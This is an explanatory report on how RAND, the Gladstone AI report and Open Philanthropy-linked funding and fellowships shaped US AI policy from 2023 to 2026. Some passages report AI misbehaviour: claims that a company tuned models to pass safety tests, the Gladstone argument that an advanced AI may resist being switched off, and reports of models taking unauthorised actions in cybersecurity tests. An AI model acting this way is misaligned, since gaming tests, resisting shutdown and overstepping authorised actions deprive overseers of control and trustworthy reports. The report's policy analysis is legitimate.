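Most of the overlapping ideas were already circulating, some of them inside the government. Nevo pointed out that the provisions on model weights were already part of the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House. Seven companies agreed to the first of these commitments in July 2023. They also promised outside testing before release and more sharing of information about risks, which are voluntary versions of the two recommendations that section 4 lacks.

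The rules on foreign cloud customers built on Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021. That order was meant to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services. Biden's order extended the approach to foreigners who rent computing power to train large AI models.

Biden told officials to incorporate existing government guidance on DNA screening, so agencies had worked on the problem before RAND's drafts. Alstott and another witness, Murdick, both supported screening at the September hearing.

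The origin of the computing thresholds is less clear. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that various scholars and AI companies have supported regulating models by the computing power used to train them. RAND was therefore probably not alone in favouring this approach, but the paper's account doesn't show who first suggested the 10^26 threshold to the White House. Matheny's April 2023 testimony does show that RAND was an early public advocate of reporting rules for large clusters and training runs.

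### Did RAND originate the ideas or write up the White House's?

According to Liberty Nation, a conservative news site, an AI researcher quoted by Politico said RAND had gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation" by first recommending key provisions instead of just helping the administration draft its own priorities.

By that standard, RAND's defence is weaker than it sounds. Cruz accused RAND of playing down its work by calling it "initial recommendations". A think tank that makes the first recommendations may have more influence than one that drafts paragraphs on request, even if officials later rewrite all of its text.

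The best evidence that RAND originated any part of the order is the phrase "initial recommendations", Matheny's early testimony and the shared 10^26 figure. The figure is not conclusive, because Alstott could have taken it from a White House draft if he was already helping with the order when he testified in September. A dated RAND memo that proposed 10^26 before any government draft did would be much stronger evidence.

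RAND's statement to Fox supports a different account, in which officials already knew roughly what they wanted and asked for technical help. The voluntary commitments, the 2021 cloud order and the existing DNA guidance all fit that account. Technical help can still matter a great deal, because if an official asks which models should face a reporting rule, the adviser who supplies the threshold determines which companies have to comply.

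RAND and the White House may also have drawn on the same people and ideas. Matheny and Alstott had both recently worked at the White House. Matheny led its policy on technology and national security before he joined RAND in July 2022, according to the biography he gave the House Science Committee, *Jason Matheny Biography* (U.S. Congress, 2023). Alstott had been an assistant director at the White House science office and a director at the National Security Council. Biden's order later directed the science office to write the DNA framework.

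Documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that Matheny also brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan, and the federal government reimbursed it each month. He was still there in December 2024, by then as the White House's special adviser for AI, the title he used in a talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, transcribed as *International AI Policy* (2024).

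Buchanan told the Examiner that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that he had followed all legal and ethics rules. The documents concern his hiring and show how few people were involved in this area of policy, but they do not show that he put RAND's ideas into the order. Former colleagues with similar views could have reached the same recommendations without one side persuading the other.

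Nevo gave a similar explanation for the links between AI security experts and effective altruism. He said the movement was until recently one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone who had spent long in the field had probably dealt with it. This makes the connections less suspicious, but it also means officials who consulted several experts may have heard much the same view from each.

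RAND probably had the most influence on the reporting rules for large clusters and training runs. It was an early public advocate of such rules and had the technical knowledge to suggest thresholds. The White House probably already wanted to protect model weights, screen DNA orders and monitor foreign cloud customers. Officials who asked RAND for help with catastrophic risks presumably already thought those risks were important, and the evidence does not show that RAND persuaded a reluctant White House to take them seriously.

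### What happened to the order?

In April 2024 two RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order, and suggested that Congress consider more permanent laws. Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. On 23 January he told officials in Executive Order 14179 to end all the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

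The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* said that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" is a fair description of section 4, which mostly required companies to report information. The government could have used that information to justify stricter rules later, but it had not yet limited what companies could release.

The Trump administration later returned to one of the ideas it had rejected. Fortune (2026) reported in May on new agreements under which the government would evaluate AI models before their release. The agency involved is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. These evaluations are closer to Alstott's third recommendation than anything in section 4 is, although he wanted assessments to be compulsory.

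Trump then signed another order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes it as softer than an earlier draft and presents the change as a sign of technology executives' power over the White House. RAND still offers advice under Trump, and told Fox that much of its analysis now concerns parts of his action plan, including AI evaluations and biosecurity. But Trump's officials had no loyalty to Biden's order or the advisers behind it, so their return to testing before release suggests that the idea could win support in the White House without Matheny's former colleagues there to promote it.

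## How was the State Department's Gladstone report made, and what came of it?

In November 2022 the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company, for $250,000 to assess the dangers of advanced AI. The report came out on 11 March 2024. Its three authors proposed outlawing training the most powerful AI models, and news outlets presented their work as a government-commissioned warning of human extinction. There is no public sign that the report led directly to any law or executive order, but one of its authors has kept presenting similar scenarios to Congress.

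### How did a four-person company get the contract?

Gladstone's founders helped create the demand for the report. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris had earlier run an AI start-up. Jeremie Harris explained in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that OpenAI's 2020 release of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, convinced them that AI was about to improve much faster. They began briefing officials in 2021 with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who was then Gladstone's chief executive.

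Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but thought another office should deal with them, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. In late 2021, Gladstone found a more receptive audience in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose staff work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. After further briefings, the bureau asked in October 2022 for bids to write a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the contract and delivered a 247-page report on 26 February 2024.

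The bureau therefore hired people who had already told it that AI was dangerous, so the contract is weak evidence that the government had become alarmed independently. This doesn't make the report's findings wrong, and few specialists had studied the subject before ChatGPT's release.

### Whom did the authors interview?

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) write in *Defense in Depth*, the report's public summary, that they talked to more than 200 people over 13 months. They list American, British and Canadian officials, cloud computing companies, AI safety organisations, security experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI companies.

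Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the authors already knew the field's main contributors and tried to reach every important group, including people who doubted the risks. They talked to executives and to policy, safety and research staff at the AI companies. They also held workshops where weapons experts from several federal agencies looked for faults in their analysis.

The report's most alarming material came from employees of AI companies, quoted without their names or their employers' names. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes several of these accounts. One employee said their company was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another feared their company could not contain the human-level AI it expected to build soon. A person with "direct knowledge" of one company believed it was adjusting its models to pass safety tests.

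Jeremie Harris said many of these people thought they would lose their influence at work if they spoke publicly. Anonymity probably made them more candid, but it also prevents readers from checking whether the complaints came from one company or several, and how much each person could have known.

### What can interviews show about the risk?

Interviews are good evidence that something is happening. If an engineer has watched colleagues adjust a model to pass a test, one truthful account is enough to show that it happened at that company. It is much harder to tell from interviews how common a problem is or how likely a disaster is.

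The report's passage on whether companies could control their own AI systems relied on three of the roughly 200 people interviewed. A sceptic could reasonably assume that they were the three most worried, so in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who shares many of the fears expressed in the report, asked what percentage of those interviewed thought their company was unprepared. Even if only 5 per cent of 200 people had been badly worried, there would have been ten of them to quote.

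Gladstone asked experts at leading AI companies for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, according to Egan's CNN article, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. Gladstone cautioned that these estimates were informal and probably biased.

It is also unclear what the experts were estimating. Mowshowitz pointed out that an election result can have global and irreversible effects. If the question meant something like 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, he thought the low end of the range was about right.

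No such disaster happened in 2024, but that is only weak evidence against the estimates. If the chance had really been 20 per cent, there would still have been an 80 per cent chance of a year without one. Someone who began 2024 thinking 20 per cent and 1 per cent equally plausible should have ended it still giving the higher figure a 45 per cent chance of being right.

A survey avoids some of these problems because researchers ask everyone the same question and report all the answers. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified that people would lose control of AI, the figure rose to 10 per cent. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause,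 so the wording, or differences in who answered, must have affected the results. Surveys and interviews both collect opinions, which can't measure the probability of an event that has never happened.

### Weaponisation and loss of control

The Gladstone report warns of two main dangers. The first is weaponisation, in which someone uses AI to attack other people, for example by designing a pathogen, spreading disinformation on a huge scale or directing a swarm of drones. A related document describes a hypothetical AI system that could crash the North American electric grid when a user types a one-sentence command.

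The second danger is loss of control. The Gladstone report argues that an AI system can't achieve its goal once someone has turned it off, so a sufficiently advanced one may try to stop people from doing so. The report treats AGI as the main source of this danger and defines it as AI that outperforms humans in every area that matters to the economy or to strategy.

The Gladstone report argues that competition increases both dangers. The first company to reach AGI can expect most of the profit, so every company has reason to move fast and little reason to pay for safety measures that earn nothing. Poor security then lets other countries steal the results. The report says that attempts to steal models would probably succeed without government help, "if they have not already".

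In their public summary, Harris and colleagues supported these claims mostly with material from or about the AI companies. Six of the 14 references are statements or documents by OpenAI, Anthropic or their staff, and five are news articles about AI companies and their leaders. Two others cite their own earlier survey of the technology, and one cites a mathematical paper on why AI systems might seek power. The companies know their systems best, but they also benefit when investors and officials believe those systems will soon be extraordinarily powerful.

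### What did the authors want the government to do?

The plan has five parts, which the authors call lines of effort.

| Aim | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Stabilise AI development within one to three years | An observatory to track advanced AI, temporary safety rules, a task force to oversee them, controls on the chip supply chain |
| Prepare the government | Training for officials, warning signs of an AI incident, contingency plans |
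| Improve the science | Federal money for safety research, technical standards |
| Pass permanent laws, for four years ahead and beyond | A licensing agency, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers |
| Extend the rules abroad | A treaty, an international AI agency, joint chip controls with allies |

The licensing agency would have gone further than RAND's 2023 proposals. AI companies would have needed permission to train or release models above one level of computing power, and Congress would have made it illegal to train models above a second, higher limit. The agency could have raised the upper limit as evidence of safety accumulated, or lowered it if existing models proved dangerous.

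The authors chose the limits using a measure they called breakout time, which is how long someone starting from nothing would need to train a model as good as the best existing one. In their example, they aimed to keep breakout time for a model like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, at 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

By a rough calculation, that target would have required regulators to track quite small collections of chips, which helps explain the report's emphasis on hardware controls. An outside estimate that Mowshowitz cites puts GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Finishing in 18 months would take about 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second, which some 450 of Nvidia's H100 chips could supply at full theoretical speed. Real training runs are less efficient and might need a thousand or more. Meta alone expected to have 350,000 of these chips by the end of 2024.

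They suggested that the government explore making some chip exports conditional on built-in technology that reveals whether a chip is being used in a large training run. They also wanted it to urgently consider whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, with prison as a possible penalty. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back once they are published. Under their proposals, the agency might also have blocked the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though they conceded that this could harm American companies and prove unworkable.

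### How did a "worst case" become a headline?

Harris and colleagues state on the first page of their summary that their views do not reflect those of the State Department or the government. They call the timing and degree of the risk "highly uncertain", and write that some of their recommendations may be flawed and that experts should check them. The summary does not use the phrase "extinction-level threat", although a footnote defines catastrophic risks to include human extinction. The full report uses the phrase to describe what advanced AI could do in a worst case.

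TIME obtained the report before publication. Its headline used "extinction-level" without the report's worst-case qualifier, as did a shorter title on the same article, "AI Poses Extinction-Level Risk, State-Funded Report Says". The article itself included the worst-case wording and quoted the disclaimer.

Other outlets used similar labels. CNN's headline kept the word "could" but attributed the warning to a "State Dept.-commissioned report". Fox Business ran the headline *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*. The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models* focused on the prison terms, and its full headline called the document a "US report".

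Most of these labels are accurate, since the department commissioned and paid for the work. Egan also quoted a State Department official who stressed that the report did not represent the government's views. But an aide who saw only the headlines could easily have told a legislator that the State Department was warning of extinction.

Gladstone also used the commission in its publicity. It began its announcement, quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, by saying that the State Department had commissioned the "first-ever assessment" of these risks. Mowshowitz found little in the report that would persuade an informed sceptic, but thought its official backing might give newcomers "social permission" to take the arguments seriously.

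### What did critics object to?

Greg Allen, who had testified alongside Alstott and Murdick in September 2023, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs. He expected it to keep its policy of asking for more information above a threshold, unless there was some outside shock. Allen also doubted that a ban on publishing model weights would work, because developers could move to Europe. Edouard Harris replied that open-source software was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the authors had spent a long time looking for alternatives to a ban. He did not think they could avoid recommending one, because nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model.

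Parts of the plan might also have been unconstitutional. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how far American law would let the government constrain dangerous AI. They conclude that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. They call the classification of AI research a classic prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it is published, which American courts seldom allow. Scher raises these doubts although he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants strict limits on AI.

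Mowshowitz supported the plan's structure but thought its limits were far too low. The report's example limit would have banned training above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level at which President Biden's executive order required companies to report. The outside estimate put GPT-4 above the example limit, though TIME described the limit as slightly above GPT-4. Mowshowitz thought 10^27 was the lowest realistic level for a ban. One of the authors replied that the numbers were all illustrative, because any fixed threshold would soon be out of date, and that the report included this explanation in several places. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said readers would treat the numbers as proposals anyway.

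He also thought the report neglected the best arguments against regulation, which are that governments often regulate badly and that large companies can learn to turn rules to their own advantage. The report did address other objections, including the damage to American competitiveness and the possibility that AI would develop slowly enough to make regulation harmful.

Gladstone also had a commercial interest in one of its recommendations, because it sells AI briefings to officials and its plan called for the government to invest heavily in educating officials about AI. TIME noted the overlap but did not report a reply to it. The Harrises cited their start-up background as evidence that they had the industry's interests at heart, and said they feared a catastrophe that would shut down AI research for everyone, but neither point addresses the sale of briefings. Commercial interest alone, however,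 would not explain why the plan also proposed prison for people who publish model weights.

The best-known criticism of other AI advisers is that effective altruist donors pay them. That criticism applies less to the Gladstone report, because the State Department paid for it and Mowshowitz wrote that Gladstone had no funding from or links to the movement. The report still presents much the same scenarios and remedies as many people whom those donors support.

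### Did officials act on the report?

The State Department did not tell TIME whether the bureau had added AI to the risks it monitors, the decision the report was meant to inform. Asked about the report, a White House spokesperson praised Biden's executive order and urged Congress to pass a bipartisan law, but did not endorse any of Gladstone's proposals. Biden had signed that order four months before Gladstone delivered the finished report, so the report can't have shaped it. Gladstone's earlier briefings and workshops might have, but no public evidence connects them to the order.

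The government soon took the opposite position on open models. In July 2024 the Commerce Department concluded there was no need at that point to restrict companies from making the key components of powerful AI systems widely available, Fortune (2024) reported. The Trump administration went further in its 2025 action plan, saying the government should create "a supportive environment for open models", according to R Street.

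The report's most visible legacy in Congress is Beall's later work. He had left Gladstone by the time the report came out, and on the same day he launched Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC, which is a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. It aimed to raise millions of dollars and get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024, but Congress passed no such law. Beall, a co-author of a government-commissioned assessment, was therefore campaigning for new laws on its subject from the day it was published.

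Beall then became president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. On 25 June 2025 he testified before the House Select Committee on the CCP at a hearing on competition with China, recorded in the committee's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). According to a summary by Nimitz Tech, he said the United States was in two races: the familiar one with China for economic and military power, and one against time to control artificial superintelligence.

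This framing suited the committee. In his review of the Gladstone report, Mowshowitz had written that national security officials tend to respond only to concrete scenarios, often ones with a foreign enemy. He advised emphasising such threats to them, though he thought most of the danger came from AI systems themselves. Beall presented both foreign threats and dangers from AI systems. He also presented regulation as a way to avoid something worse. In Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, he blamed America's shortage of nuclear power largely on "regulatory overcorrection" and argued for smart federal guardrails now.

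Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat on the committee, told Beall his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people. He described the bill as already under way, so Beall's testimony that day is unlikely to have prompted it.

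Beall was also among the experts who met lawmakers in April 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", Carrier Management (2026) reported. By then many others were giving the same warning, so Crane's question can't be traced to Gladstone.

### How does the report look in late 2026?

Gladstone could report AI company employees' concerns only anonymously in 2024, but those concerns are now public. By September 2026, the July letter from AI company employees had more than 1,300 signatories, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to Fortune. This makes it much less likely that Gladstone had just found a few unusually anxious people, although the signatories chose to sign and so may not be typical.

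**Loss of control.** Fortune also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated models that took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Some of those actions caused real harm or could have. The companies could stop and investigate, so these incidents fall well short of a system escaping all human control. But they are the kind of early evidence that the Gladstone report lacked in 2024, when it had to rely mainly on theory.

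By April 2026 one AI company was restricting a new model to selected customers because the model could apparently hack banks and government agencies. That is closer to the Gladstone report's electric grid scenario than anything available when the report was written. The report also warned about theft, and gave more prominence to stolen weights than to distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one without needing its weights. Much recent concern, though, is about distillation. Mahmood (2026) discussed Chinese copying of American models in testimony to the House China committee, citing Google and Anthropic reports on distillation.

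The Gladstone report noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Nvidia had all said AGI could arrive by 2028, while others expected it much later. The companies' forecast looks more plausible than it did in 2024 because AI has become much better at programming, but no model yet outperforms people at everything important.

Allen's prediction about the plan has held up so far, since no federal law forbids training models with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Control over the release of models has changed more than he expected. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed in June that, under government pressure, it would at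 first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that federal officials had vetted. Brookings (2026) reported that the administration also directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models. These restrictions were not a permanent ban, and by November Anthropic was offering a version of its newest model to the public.

In practice, this resembled the release approval that Gladstone had recommended, but without the law, the agency or the published thresholds that would have told companies which models needed approval. The administration's formal policy is milder. According to R&D World, it asks developers to volunteer access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Such reviews depend on the kind of testing that Gladstone distrusted. It argued that a test can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model has none.

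Congress is considering milder versions of the tiers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would impose transparency and incident-reporting rules on a developer as soon as it trained a model past a set amount of computing power. Larger developers would have heavier duties, with about five companies in the top tier. Three states have passed laws on advanced AI safety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that incident reporting is common in such laws and that American bills often set a high computing threshold. Gladstone also used computing power as its measure, but its example would have banned models that these laws would only require companies to report on.

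Companies have moved furthest from the report's recommendations on open models. Within about three weeks in April 2026, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek each released a new model with downloadable weights. Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese, so an American ban would not have stopped them. Allen had raised a similar objection about Europe.

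## What did reporters find about the money behind these channels?

Reporters found that Open Philanthropy paid for the first Horizon fellows, supplied almost all of CSET's funding and gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023. They also found close ties between Open Philanthropy and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and that AI companies were helping to pay for other congressional fellows. Brendan Bordelon of Politico, a mainstream Washington news outlet, did most of the early reporting. The Washington Examiner, a conservative paper, did much of the later work.

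### Politico's first report, October 2023

Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* on 13 October 2023. The article's basic facts were solid, since Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website and none of the organisations that replied to Politico disputed the grants.

Politico concluded from those facts that the network was pushing officials to put an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda, which might benefit AI companies with ties to the network. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain in this way only if the funded experts persuaded Congress to adopt licensing, and if licensing hurt smaller rivals more than it hurt the two companies. Congress never adopted licensing. Experts disagreed about who would bear the cost, and one of Anthropic's founders had publicly opposed it.

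The funder, Open Philanthropy, and the think tanks all denied that the money bought influence. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said strict guidelines stop any funder from affecting its analysis. CSET said it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. CNAS said it accepts money from a broad range of sources if the purpose fits its mission. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said many of its AI policy grantees don't share its concern about catastrophic risks. The think tanks were describing their own rules, and Politico did not report any test of whether those rules work.

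Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, compared the network to the one that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had recently built in Washington. He told Politico it was "the same playbook".

Some retellings made the story sound more sinister. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, published in the business magazine Fortune four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. "Covertly" was too strong, since a public website listed the fellows' names and host offices, though Horizon had declined to tell Politico how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

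Several effective altruists accused Politico of bias and of holding critics to a lower standard than defenders, in a thread on their own online forum titled *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*. One commenter disagreed, and thought it very reasonable to raise the investments, board seats and marriage that connected Open Philanthropy to AI companies. The same person guessed, with 70 per cent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky beside other companies and foundations that advise Congress on legislation.

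### The grants

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | The first group of fellows | Politico |
| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million | Not given | Washington Examiner |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI | Politico |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity | Politico |
| CSET | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million | Not given | Politico |
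| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Not given | Politico |
| CNAS | 2020 and other years | Not given | Dangers from advanced AI | Politico |

Some of these figures are better supported than others. Hiday acknowledged RAND's 2023 total when he denied that it had affected RAND's recommendations, and CSET confirmed that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows after the first grant. He said the number would depend on how many fellows and host offices chose to extend for another year. The $11.8 million figure comes only from the Examiner, which attributed the money to Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures.

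Among the grants listed here, CSET received more than three times as much as RAND and Horizon combined. RAND's grants were unusually flexible. Its president, Jason Matheny, could spend both at his discretion, so Open Philanthropy did not have to approve each project, but it had chosen to trust someone Politico called a luminary of effective altruism. One of the CNAS grants, in 2020, went specifically to Paul Scharre, who later advocated licensing.

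Reporters also cited work backed by the same money without mentioning the funder. In December 2023, VentureBeat, a technology news site, published an article about protecting AI models from theft. Its reporter had interviewed Anthropic's head of information security and Sella Nevo of RAND. The reporter then read Politico's coverage and found that Open Philanthropy had helped fund both Nevo's centre and the RAND report she had written about. She told readers that her first article had left out important context.

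### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2023, the ties between Open Philanthropy, the think tanks and the two AI companies included investments, board seats, a marriage and old friendships. Several of these ties have since ended, and one has become closer.

| Tie in 2023 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 | He and Tuna moved their shares to a non-profit in early 2025 |
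| Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw AI policy at Open Philanthropy, was one of Anthropic's four board members | He left the board in 2024 |
| Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy and former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | He joined Anthropic himself in 2025 |
| Matheny belonged to the trust that selects part of Anthropic's board | His term ended on 31 December 2023 |
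| Helen Toner, a director at CSET, sat on OpenAI's board | She left in November 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory | Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more commercial |

Moskovitz also ran a software company, Asana, in which OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in 2016. Asana and OpenAI shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo. Karnofsky had once roomed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and had sat on OpenAI's board until 2021.

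These ties could have affected policy advice in different ways. Moskovitz's shares gave him a financial stake in legislation, which a past friendship does not, although he told Politico that he would put any returns into philanthropy. Muehlhauser's position was perhaps the most awkward, because he was helping to govern Anthropic while working for a major funder of research on how to regulate it. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. RAND called Matheny "financially disinterested" and said it had reviewed his place on the trust for conflicts. Anthropic declined to comment on the record, and OpenAI would not discuss its ties to Open Philanthropy.

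### Politico follows the companies' money, then RAND's

Politico also examined industry funding. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 3 December 2023) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for the six AI fellows whom AAAS, the science association, had sent to the Senate.

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. He proposed it to the association's head at a dinner in July, then asked friends who ran AI companies to fund it. By October the fellows were in Senate offices. Google and OpenAI said they had never given to the association before. Mundie insisted he had acted on his own initiative, and OpenAI agreed. The association said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked.

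Bordelon also found that Horizon had given the programme $150,000, which Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, described as leftover general funds. AI companies and a group that Open Philanthropy had launched were therefore paying for the same fellows, which makes it hard to divide Washington's AI advisers neatly into a safety camp and an industry camp.

Other fellowships openly carried company names. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had one technology fellow "presented by" Google and another by Facebook, in the offices of Barbara Lee and Bennie Thompson. Both companies denied having influence over the placements. Zach Graves, who runs the Foundation for American Innovation, said the arrangement was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. TechCongress started with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but its founder said it had taken no corporate money for the previous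 two years and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford.

In mid-December Politico reported on RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. According to Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, a summary of the article, Politico relied on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. The recording is the better evidence, but it doesn't show how much of the order RAND wrote. The Washington Examiner later quoted Matheny as telling the meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", but informing an order can mean anything from answering a technical question to supplying the text.

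*The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a repost of a follow-up interview with Bordelon in Politico's newsletter, described growing concern inside RAND. Some employees feared that, after taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruists' ideas into policy. Their concern matters because they knew RAND from the inside, but it is not evidence that the money changed any finding. Nevo told VentureBeat that RAND has given policymakers research and analysis for decades, and that Politico had written about this work in a "conspiratorial tone."

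### What did Congress ask about the money?

The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee raised a different concern that same month in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the government's AI Safety Institute. NIST planned to pay outside organisations for research on AI safety. The legislators objected that it had not announced an open competition for the grants, and they questioned the quality of some AI safety research.

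The committee was asking how an agency would spend public money, so its letter does not confirm Politico's account of private influence. But the two concerns overlap, because in a small field where a few donors support many of the researchers, an agency that skips open competition could easily end up funding organisations that already share a donor. Both parties' leaders signed the letter, so it is hard to dismiss as partisan.

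Ted Cruz's inquiries in 2024 were more partisan and made broader claims. Before or around the time his September letter to RAND became public, he also wrote to federal agencies about their use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law that lets them borrow outside experts. According to the Washington Examiner, he argued it was reasonable to fear that AI fellows were shaping policy for their organisations' funders, naming Moskovitz. He also claimed that large AI companies were influencing the Biden administration from within to hold back competition.

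One such arrangement brought Ben Buchanan into a senior White House role from CSET, a think tank whose dominant donor was Open Philanthropy. Taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, ultimately covered his White House salary.

The Examiner also noted that Buchanan had helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and that Anthropic later supported those restrictions. But Anthropic's letter supporting them dates from early 2025, after Trump had returned to office, so it is evidence that the company agreed with the policy, not that Buchanan adopted it for the company's sake. The Examiner cautioned that Buchanan's ties to CSET did not prove that its donors had dictated his views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

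### Lobbyists and rival lobbyists

The safety groups worked mainly through fellowships and think tanks until late 2023, when the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety each registered lobbyists for the first time. Bordelon reported in Politico in February 2024, in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, that each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. The Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, and had organised a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023.

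Lobbying disclosures support the spending figures, but they can't establish the motive. Critics told Politico that the campaign was a well-funded smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. That would be an odd description of a group that wanted strict rules for advanced models. The criticism makes more sense if it means that debating extinction leaves less time for rules on products already in use.

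At that first quarter's rate, the two groups together would have spent about $800,000 a year. Lazzaro had reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, though on many subjects besides AI. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a critic of the safety groups described the money supporting AI policy fellows and staff as "overwhelmingly lopsided" in those groups' favour. He may well have been right about that money, but lobbying spending did not favour the safety groups.

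Politico soon reported on industry's own lobbying as well. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) described months of conversations between IBM, its allies and Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI. Obernolte said more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were really so dangerous, and called licensing "the wrong path". His co-chair, Ted Lieu, wanted to know what harm a law would prevent before he supported one. The timing suggests that IBM's lobbying may have contributed to these doubts, but both men could have had them without any company's influence.

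### The Washington Examiner's investigations

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner added to Politico's reporting on Horizon. It reported that Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director of programmes had both worked at CSET, which Matheny had founded, and that Matheny had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. A small group had therefore helped run or advise three of the organisations that supplied officials with AI expertise. The Examiner also found that the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken Horizon fellows, which fits poorly with the idea of a single political network. Horizon replied that its fellows and its many donors span the ideological spectrum.

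The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* also looked at the Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of reporters who cover AI in other newsrooms. NBC told its audience that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, provides some of Tarbell's money. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy and that donors have no editorial control. The arrangement resembles Horizon's, except that the fellows work for editors instead of legislators. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy that covers Congress.

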